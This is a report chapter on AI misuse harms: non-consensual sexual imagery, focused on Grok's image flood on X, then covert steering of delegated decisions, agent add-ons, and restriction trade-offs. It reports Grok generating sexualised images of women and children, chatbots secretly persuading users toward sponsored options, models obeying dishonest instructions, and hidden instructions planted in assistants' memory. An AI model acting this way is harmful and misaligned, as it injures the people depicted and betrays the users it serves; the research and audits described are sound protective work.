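In the third case, someone who posts a holiday photograph has agreed to people looking at it, but not to anyone making a sexual version of it. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images requires "specific" consent "for that generation or manipulation", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

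The definition covers only images that are intimate as well as made without consent. Politicians seldom agree to satire, so a test based on consent alone would cover much of it. A picture of a minister as a circus clown isn't covered, but a sexual picture of the same minister is, no matter how pointed the satire.

The account based on sexual autonomy fits the definition most closely in all four cases. Many political cartoons might be wrong under an account based on dignity, and a labelled fake would be acceptable under one based on reputation. These other accounts still help explain how much harm an image does. For example, a teacher may lose her job because of what parents believe about the image.

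Sources also define "intimate" differently. Some of the estimates below count pictures of people in swimwear, whereas the EU ban covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. Many of the images that caused the outcry of January 2026 may therefore fall outside the ban.

### Images of children

Sexual images of children are illegal, and consent is no defence. This is true even if the image is labelled, the person requesting it promises to keep it private, or the original picture was posted publicly.

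INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that AI can produce such material without starting from a photograph of any child. The material can still have victims. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes people using AI to make new images of children whom others had already abused. Victims report humiliation and a loss of control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic.

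Some of the people who make these images are children. Bengio and colleagues cite schools where pupils used AI apps to make sexual images of their classmates, mostly girls.

### How common it is

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. *Traces of Abuse* cites a survey of 16,000 people, apparently the same one, in which 22.6% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse. If it is the same survey, generated images would be a small part of the total. But the survey predates the events on X described below, and it doesn't count people who don't know that an image of them exists.

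*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that most earlier studies covered the actual sharing of images. It found little research on how many people have had images created of them or on threats to share images.

Surveys of teenagers often ask instead whether they know a victim. Safer by Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a company page from the child-protection group Thorn, reports that one in eight teenagers personally knew someone who had been a target. This doesn't mean that one in eight had been targets, since all 800 pupils at a school could answer yes because they know the same victim.

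A third method is to search for the images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six women members. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images live on the sites. Twenty-two had pages that put a link to an image tool beside their biography or portrait. For 37, the search engine still listed a result, but the content might have been removed or never existed. A member could be in more than one of these groups. The audit is stronger evidence that people look for such images of female politicians than that one in six women members has been depicted in them.

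Fontana and colleagues cite a study of 20 popular websites that make these images, many of which advertise images of women specifically. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted contributors to the relevant categories of two unnamed forums. One had 12,151 and the other 10,160, compared with 1,880 at a well-known site that closed in May 2025. The 10,160 figure includes contributors to anything tagged as AI-generated or as showing a celebrity, so some of them probably contributed only to material other than sexual deepfakes.

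### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. It has a public account on X, and in December 2025 it became able to edit images. Users could ask it to alter a photograph of someone, and it would post the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users asked it to undress women and children.

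Three teams estimated how many of the images were sexual. The *Times* reporters sorted the pictures with AI models and checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gave the share of images that were sexual but not the total number.

| Source | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
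|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |

These estimates show that Grok produced millions of sexualised images, but not how many were made without consent. CCDH included people in swimwear and did not report how many images lacked consent, as SpaceDaily noted. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves.

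CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in CCDH's 11-day period, so:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the estimate by reporting "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and "sexualised" is a broader category than the legal one. Even a small fraction of that number would be a grave failure. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

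### What changed after January

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the following week it said it would block requests to put real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions covered Grok's public account but not its app or website. In Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters found that the chatbot sometimes still made such images, even after they warned it that the subjects did not consent.

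Fontana and colleagues studied the public account from 19 February to 27 March, after both changes. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 50,041 contained a Grok image they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person confirmed that in 1,526 of them, the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had supplied it.

The researchers couldn't check consent, so they looked at how users described the person in the picture. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, the user claimed to be that person. Excluding those cases lowers the share of conversations with images from 3.05% to 2.94%, or 1,469 cases.

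The 65% and 3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the January estimates covered any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. Both the number of images and the sexual share probably fell, but no study has measured the two periods the same way. X's restrictions left gaps, since confirmed cases recurred throughout the five weeks.

Most cases targeted one person, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model classed 23% as private individuals, but it assigned people to the right public role only 52% of the time, so the 23% figure is very rough.

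Of the 839 users involved, 170 made more than one request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine users accounted for a fifth of all cases. X could have prevented many of these cases by watching for repeat requesters, at least until those users opened new accounts.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material remained on Grok's own platform.

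### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026), the law limited Ofcom's power to examine how standalone chatbots create illegal images, so it looked at whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of those images spreading. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had issued no provisional finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The UK's privacy regulator also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

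The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the case as still open. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok, which seems right because Grok's account posted directly on the platform.

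### What agents add to image generators

Gabriel and colleagues expected agents to help with blackmail, as well as the automated targeting and distribution mentioned earlier. The evidence for distribution is good. Fontana and colleagues explain that an abuser once had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image privately and post it somewhere else, whereas on X one public request did all of this.

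Users, not Grok, picked the victims, one at a time. Software working through a list of names could have made the pages that Shultz and colleagues found for 22 politicians, but the audit doesn't establish how they were made. Criminals use sexual deepfakes for blackmail, but there seems to be no well-documented case of an agent that selected victims, made the images and sent the threats by itself. The phishing experiments showed that an agent could already do the research and messaging, so this part of the chapter's warning is plausible but unproven.

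### Testing when the output could be a crime

Someone who tests a model for fraud can read the email it writes and delete it, but a tester who gets a model to produce a sexual image of a child may have committed a crime, whatever the purpose. A volunteer's consent can't make that test lawful. For tests with images of adults, testers can use pictures of themselves or of volunteers who have agreed to that specific use.

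Testers can instead test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model declines a written request while image generation is switched off. This measures the model's willingness to comply but not its ability to produce such images.

They can also test the classifiers meant to catch the images. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Fontana and colleagues' model flagged 2,643 conversations, of which 1,526 were real cases, so its precision was about 58%. A person could correct the false alarms, but nobody reviewed everything the model did not flag.

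The model may have missed more abusive conversations than its reported recall of about 98% suggests. Fontana and colleagues conclude from a check on 200 conversations that it probably missed few cases. But the model had flagged half of those 200, compared with only 5% of the whole collection. The reported recall implies about one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, the model would have missed about 470 abusive conversations among the 47,398 it had not flagged, and the true share of abusive conversations would be nearer 4% than 3%. One miss is far too few for a firm estimate, but recall from a balanced sample can mislead when real cases are rare.

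A more direct test needs legal permission. In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would change the law so it could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability. Regulators can also run their own checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes Ofcom's plan to test both services in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled.

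Independent researchers have less protection, even when they only observe. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data through the channel that EU law provides, and X refused. They then used ten of their own accounts to collect public posts, and they say this probably broke X's rules. Their university's ethics board approved the work. Only one person reviewed the flagged conversations, so that others would not have to see them.

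### What the law forbids

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person online without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove the images after a complaint. UK law goes further by making it illegal to create such images, as PYMNTS notes. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering the tools used to create these images.

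The EU amended its AI Act to ban certain AI systems that can make sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the ban covers selling a system for this purpose, selling one without reasonable safety measures against it, and using one to make such images.

| | US Take It Down Act | UK law | EU AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
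| Making an image of an adult | Not covered | Illegal | Bans using an AI system for this, though purely personal use may be exempt |
| Publishing it | Illegal | Illegal | Left to other laws |
| Supplying a tool for making it | Not covered | Illegal | Banned, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Time for platforms to remove it | 48 hours | 48 hours | No fixed deadline |

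The rule on safety measures matters most for an assistant like Grok, which has many legitimate uses. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that the rule applies where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", so a single isolated result would presumably not be enough. Regulators will have to decide how many requests for such images can succeed before the safety measures no longer count as reasonable.

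*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, objects that the EU rushed the ban and that companies can still export systems that are illegal to sell in the EU. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions were the best answer when regulators had not yet vigorously enforced the existing ones.

### Do the rules get images removed?

The best early study of the US law had discouraging results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025, a period that included the Act's passage and the closure of the well-known site a week after the House vote. They used trends in other kinds of pornography on the same forums to estimate what would have happened without these events. Posts and requests for fake images of real people rose above that estimate, and they found no sign that the forums were taking images down.

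The study concludes that much of the activity moved from the closed site to other forums. The evidence that the activity didn't fall is stronger than the evidence that it moved. On one forum the rise began before either event, and improvements in AI tools during the year would have increased fake images without affecting other pornography. The Act gave platforms a year to set up their removal process, so the study tested the effect of the criminal ban and the publicity, but not the 48-hour rule.

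Before the Act, reporting often achieved nothing. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on X in which complaints about non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about similar images got them removed quickly. X evidently could remove images when it had a strong enough reason. Deadlines now give platforms a reason in the US and the UK, where Ofcom (2026) warned them in September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place.

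Even fast removal depends on a victim finding the image, and many of the websites are small and outside the regulators' reach. Shultz and colleagues therefore recommend putting duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts. The well-known site shut down after one such supplier withdrew its service, which shows that these companies have power over websites.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps is too new to judge. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU as the ban came into force. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta that same day how they were keeping such apps off their platforms.

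## Decisions handed to an agent that someone else controls

Unlike the victims of non-consensual imagery, the victim in the last entry on Gabriel and colleagues' list is the AI system's own user. Someone who asks an assistant which savings account to open, or lets an agent do the shopping, hands over part of a decision. Gabriel and colleagues point out that the decision also passes to the agent's controller, meaning whoever determines how the agent behaves. A malicious controller can harm the user just by nudging such decisions in a bad direction.

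The controller can do this without breaking into a computer or tricking anyone into giving up a password, and may stay within the law and the terms of service. Gabriel and colleagues also think a few assistants might come to guide many others, which would let one controller influence many people.

### Four premises

The argument depends on four claims:

1. The user follows the agent's advice or lets it act.
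2. The agent does what its controller wants.
3. The controller's aims differ from the user's.
4. The user cannot tell.

If all four claims are true, the user is unknowingly making decisions that serve someone else. The third claim is about motives, but researchers can test the other three by giving an assistant a hidden goal and observing what people do.

### Experiments on steering

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. They randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

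| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

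(The accuracy figures count people who noticed no promotion as zero.)

Salvi and colleagues found that replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect on the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled it. The persuasive chatbots rarely made false claims. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a non-sponsored one and added caveats to the alternatives. People chose a sponsored book more often when the chatbot did more to play down the others, but the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately.

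The labels had no statistically significant effect, but that doesn't show that labels are useless. Each group had about 400 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly ten points, so the study could have missed a smaller one. The group with labels also took part at least two weeks after the group without them. And many participants may not have cared much which book they got, since only about a third in any group preferred their chosen book to $1.

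In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with either a neutral assistant or one that secretly favoured a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, people with the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in just over 60% of cases. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the neutral assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%. The neutral assistant also moved people to the best option in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative one. A user with a disloyal assistant therefore misses good advice as well as receiving bad advice.

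*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model, and then divided it again. The model secretly favoured one fund. A comparison group read cards slanted towards one fund instead of talking to the model.

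Among people who initially preferred the other fund, the share who changed sides was:

- 327 of 502 (65%) when the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics
- 314 of 504 (62%) when it had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive
- 153 of 435 (35%) with the cards

Since the cards were slanted too, the gap of nearly 30 points measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The gap between a disloyal assistant and an impartial one might be larger. The effect on money was smaller. About 60% of those who talked to the model then invested some of a small bonus in their strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The result also didn't hold for every subject. When people chose between food supplements, 41% changed their minds after talking to the model with only a hidden goal, compared with 46% after reading the cards.

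These financial effects are far larger than the one-point effect that eight weeks of covert political argument had in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The difference is plausible because people had asked for help with an unfamiliar financial choice and had to make it immediately, whereas participants in the political experiment may have held their views for years.

### What could prevent it

People delegate decisions to save time, and checking an agent's advice before following it can use up the time saved. A user who compares every savings account on the market, for example, has little need for the assistant. Checking also gets harder as agents do more. An agent that books a hotel may show the user only the confirmation, whereas a chatbot that suggests three hotels shows all three names.

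The second premise assumes that a controller can make an agent do anything, but the law sets some limits. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Suppose an assistant with a million users steers 5% of them into an account that pays each of them $40 a year less. Together they lose $2 million a year, but a regulator may find it hard to argue that a $40 loss is significant. Consumer law also prohibits many deceptive practices, but it can't be enforced until somebody discovers the deception. Users also can't count on the model to refuse. All five models in the book experiment promoted the sponsored titles, with no significant differences between them.

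Competition gives companies a reason to serve their customers' interests, since a provider that gives bad advice may lose business. This works well when customers can judge the result. Someone who eats a bad meal will trust the next restaurant tip less, but someone who pays slightly too much for a pension may never find out. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 87% of the people who used the manipulative assistant considered it helpful. Discovery does hurt the seller. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the promotion, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. But competition does nothing to deter a controller who isn't selling the assistant, such as a rogue employee.

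Audits are the best answer to the fourth premise. An auditor can put the same question to an assistant from hundreds of accounts and find a pattern that no single user could see. But the company under suspicion usually holds the assistant's instructions and records.

The argument is therefore most convincing for choices that users rarely make, know little about and cannot easily judge afterwards, such as many financial and medical decisions.

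### Who the controller might be

Whoever controls the agent may be a dishonest provider, an insider at an honest provider, a seller who pays for recommendations, or an outsider who plants instructions in what the agent reads. The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others.

The nearest documented case of a dishonest provider is the Chinese dating-app studio, which profited when Claude kept the app's users talking. It is an imperfect match because the users thought they were talking to people and had not knowingly asked an assistant to decide anything.

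An insider appears to have tampered with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2025 it began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, so often that one user asked why it was obsessed with the subject. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions that Grok receives with every conversation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had circumvented its review process, and it promised checks to stop employees from doing so again. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also attributed an incident that February to an unauthorised change.

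xAI says that nobody in charge approved the change, but outsiders have no independent confirmation. If its account is right, one person briefly controlled the answers a widely used assistant gave the public. The company acknowledged the problem within about two days, partly because Grok's answers were so conspicuous. An insider who made an assistant slightly more favourable to one investment fund might go unnoticed for much longer.

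There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a provider secretly selling its assistant's recommendations. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, but that is open advertising. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the provider and the buyer would both want to hide a secret deal, and few participants in the experiment noticed the steering.

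The evidence that outsiders try to influence assistants is much better. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to make assistants favour them in later conversations. Typically, a website offered a button for summarising a page with AI, and the button also passed the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. In the terms used earlier, they were abusing the assistant to influence its user.

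All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and ready-made tools for the purpose were sold openly or free to download as marketing aids. This fits Gabriel and colleagues' warning that such influence may not look like an attack. However, Microsoft counted only attempts, and nobody has measured how many users received worse advice as a result. Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several of the attempts no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

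### Add-ons

People who make add-ons for agents can also gain control of those agents. An add-on, often called a skill, combines code with written instructions, and it may get access to the user's files, passwords and network connection. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (May 2026) audited 49,943 add-ons from the public OpenClaw registry. They compared each add-on's description with what its code and instructions would have an agent do, and called every mismatch a deviation. For example, an add-on deviates if it reads passwords and its description doesn't mention this.

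They found 250,706 deviations and classified 163,754 of them by apparent cause. They attributed 18.9% of the classified deviations, about 31,000, to adversarial intent and 81.1% to developers' oversights. The oversight group includes 8,004 ambiguous deviations, and excluding them raises the adversarial share to 19.9%.

Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.8% of the add-ons, or 4,397, are malicious. The share is not a fifth, because one add-on can have many deviations. Fixed rules and an AI model assigned the intent labels behind the estimate, and no person checked them. In a separate test, the team's detector caught 28 of 44 real malicious add-ons. The audit also doesn't show how many people had installed the add-ons or suffered any loss.

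Many of the adversarial deviations involve data theft, which harms users without influencing their decisions. One add-on in the paper is more relevant to the delegation argument. It was described as a connection to a messaging service, but its text contained instructions for the agent to use it for every question and to route all interactions through a background program. Anyone who installed it would have put its maker between themselves and their own agent.

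### Sponsored answers, employers and governments

Whether a controller is misusing an agent depends on whether users have good reason to think the agent is working for them, and whether the controller exploits that belief at their expense. A controller whose aims differ from the user's isn't necessarily misusing the agent. A shop assistant also wants something different from the customer, and the customer knows it.

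If a provider shows a labelled advert beside an answer that takes no account of the advertiser, the advertiser has no control over the advice. It is misuse if the provider secretly has its assistant disparage cheaper products that would suit the user better, because the user's loss is part of the plan. Hidden steering towards an equally good product is harder to classify. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm of a bad outcome, and here only the first occurs. This is still wrong, but much less so than costing someone their savings. The book experiment complicates this further, because a "Sponsored" label shows that someone has an interest in the book but not that the chatbot is arguing for it.

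An employer's assistant may book the cheapest flight even if the employee would like a better one, because the employer is paying and the employee knows whose assistant it is. The same assistant would be misused if it quietly discouraged an employee from making a valid complaint, because that decision belongs to the employee, who asked for help with it.

Similarly, a government can openly use an assistant to encourage people to pay their taxes on time. It would be misuse if officials had the assistant secretly discourage eligible people from claiming a benefit. Two of the usual protections are weaker here, because citizens may have no other assistant to use for official business and the government may also appoint the auditors. An assistant that openly refuses to discuss a banned subject is a tool of censorship, but it isn't secretly steering anyone.

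### Wrongdoers who delegate

Sometimes the user is the wrongdoer, and the agent's obedience harms someone else. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the main task, participants saw a die roll, reported the number and received that many cents, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and the share who asked for honest reports depended on how they gave their instructions:

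- about 75% when they had to write an explicit rule for each number
- about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine
- about 15% when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit

People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. The last figure somewhat overstates this, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as dishonest.

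Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI models. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the models than from other people. But human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they lost money by refusing, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the task. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the stakes were a few cents, so the percentages are weak evidence about serious fraud today. The difference could still matter, because a dishonest manager with an agent may no longer need to find a willing employee.

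### Detecting a hidden controller

The right defence depends on who controls the agent. Microsoft advises users to guard against planted instructions by reviewing what their assistant has stored about them and deleting anything they don't recognise. Companies can search their email for suspicious links to assistants, and registries can audit add-ons before anyone installs them. SpaceDaily reports that xAI said it would publish Grok's standing instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, to make insider changes easier to spot. Publishing the instructions helps only if they are the ones in use, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

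Auditors can try to catch a provider or a paying seller by comparing an assistant's recommendations with those of an honest one. Suppose an honest assistant recommends a certain brand in 20% of conversations and a disloyal one does so in 40%. With 100 conversations each, the gap would be about three times as large as the usual random variation, which is good evidence of steering. If the disloyal assistant recommended the brand in only 22% of conversations, the auditor would need about 8,300 conversations with each to be equally sure. The auditor also has to know which brand to look for, and the controller must not recognise the test. A controller could therefore escape most audits by steering users only slightly, but would gain less from each user.

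Looking for manipulative language is unlikely to solve this. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many people changed their minds.

Another line of research traces agents to their owners. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts with a victim who can see what an agent is doing but not who is running it. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, for instance, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

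Their method needs an authorised investigator and the company that hosts the agent's model. The investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference number in a support message. The company then searches its records from around that time for the same content and finds the account. Because an operator might filter out a reference number, the investigator can instead use a secret combination of broader features, such as the tone and topics of a phone call. Chocron and colleagues tested combinations of five features:

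| Type of agent | Found, no evasion | Found, operator doesn't know the possible features | Found, operator knows them | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-reading | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversational | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a 1.5% rate of false matches is a problem when there are many conversations to search. If the company's records contained 10,000 other conversations from the same period, about 150 innocent ones would match alongside the right one. A stricter test with nine features would cut these to about 20, but it would find only 79% of the agents. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the matches as candidates for further investigation.

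The method could help the victims of a fraudster's agent if the fraudster uses a hosted model rather than one on their own computer. It offers much less to people whose own assistant is steering them, because they usually know which company runs the assistant, and the method relies on that company to search its records honestly.

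## When an assessment justifies a restriction

Knowing that a system can help with a harm doesn't settle what to do about it. Nearly every ability discussed so far is dual-use, so a restriction that stops some misuse also takes something from honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off and suggest estimating it as a product:

trade-off = value ratio × targetedness ratio

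The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the percentage by which the restriction cuts the harm, divided by the percentage by which it cuts the benefit. (The paper's formula uses the second ratio in this form, but its verbal definition inverts it.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction removes more harm than benefit.

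The invented phishing filter from earlier blocks 90% of fraudulent requests and 5% of honest ones, so its targetedness ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. Despite this high ratio, honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one, so the filter does more good than harm only if a fraudulent request does at least 55 times as much harm as an honest one does good. If four in five of the blocked fraudsters simply use another model, the threshold rises to about 280. If honest users switch just as easily, it falls back to 55, because the filter then prevents only a fifth as much harm and a fifth as much good.

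### Where to intervene

A developer can limit a model's abilities, for instance by removing sexual images from its training data, or limit who may use it and for what. An email provider or social network can block harmful material before it reaches anyone. If the material gets through, banks, software makers and victims can still reduce the damage, and the police can pursue the offender.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages, because more information is available by then. A mail filter can check the sender's address and the link, while the model that wrote the email had only the text. They make exceptions where later measures work badly, where the harm is very large, or where a restriction hardly affects legitimate users. Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions. Apps built to undress people in photographs meet the third, because they have so little legitimate use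 that even a blunt ban would affect almost no legitimate users. For spear phishing, they think better screening of incoming mail may be the most effective measure.

Some early measures make later ones more effective without blocking anything themselves. A developer that logs suspicious requests, or invisibly marks its model's output, makes it easier for others to remove the material or find its author. These measures have little effect on ordinary users, apart from some loss of privacy. Ordinary users can also benefit from stricter measures. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it.

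Restricting a model itself is harder to justify. The model has to give attackers real help that they can't get elsewhere. The restriction has to be enforceable, and it has to prevent more harm than it causes to defenders and ordinary users. Since April 2026 most of the argument has been about cyber skills, and serious critics dispute each of these premises.

### Uplift, and who reports it

The case for real uplift began with Anthropic's own tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had one by morning. This anecdote has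 no control group, but it comes closer to measuring uplift than a benchmark score does.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, doubts that most criminals need such help, because they want easy money and can still get in through flaws that are years old. By mid-September Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. The NCSC's November assessment gives this view some support, since it found nothing new in the weaknesses that AI-assisted attackers were exploiting. So far, AI has mostly made real attacks faster and more numerous, and restricting the very best exploit-writer would not remove that advantage.

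Others distrust the company making the claims. The security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complains that the company released few details and expected people to trust it. This complaint was fair in June, but it is weaker now that government institutes with no models to sell have tested the same systems and found large advances. However, the institutes have mostly measured capability rather than uplift. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and that question remains hard to settle.

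### How far behind are open-weight models?

In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a restriction achieves little if a criminal can download a model that is just as good. The same month, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

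Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two on 70 short tasks and on AISI's simulated networks, then checked how much earlier the closest-matching closed model had been released. The lag it measured was six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Epoch AI placed that model's successor, GLM-5.3, on an index built from cyber benchmarks, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), about a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot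 AI.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closest closed match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August) | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
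| AISI, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4–5 months |

In AISI's July tests, open models lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Open models seem to be further behind on cyber skills than in general, at least by Epoch AI's measures. Epoch AI puts the average general lag since January at four months. Raschka (2026) calculates a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

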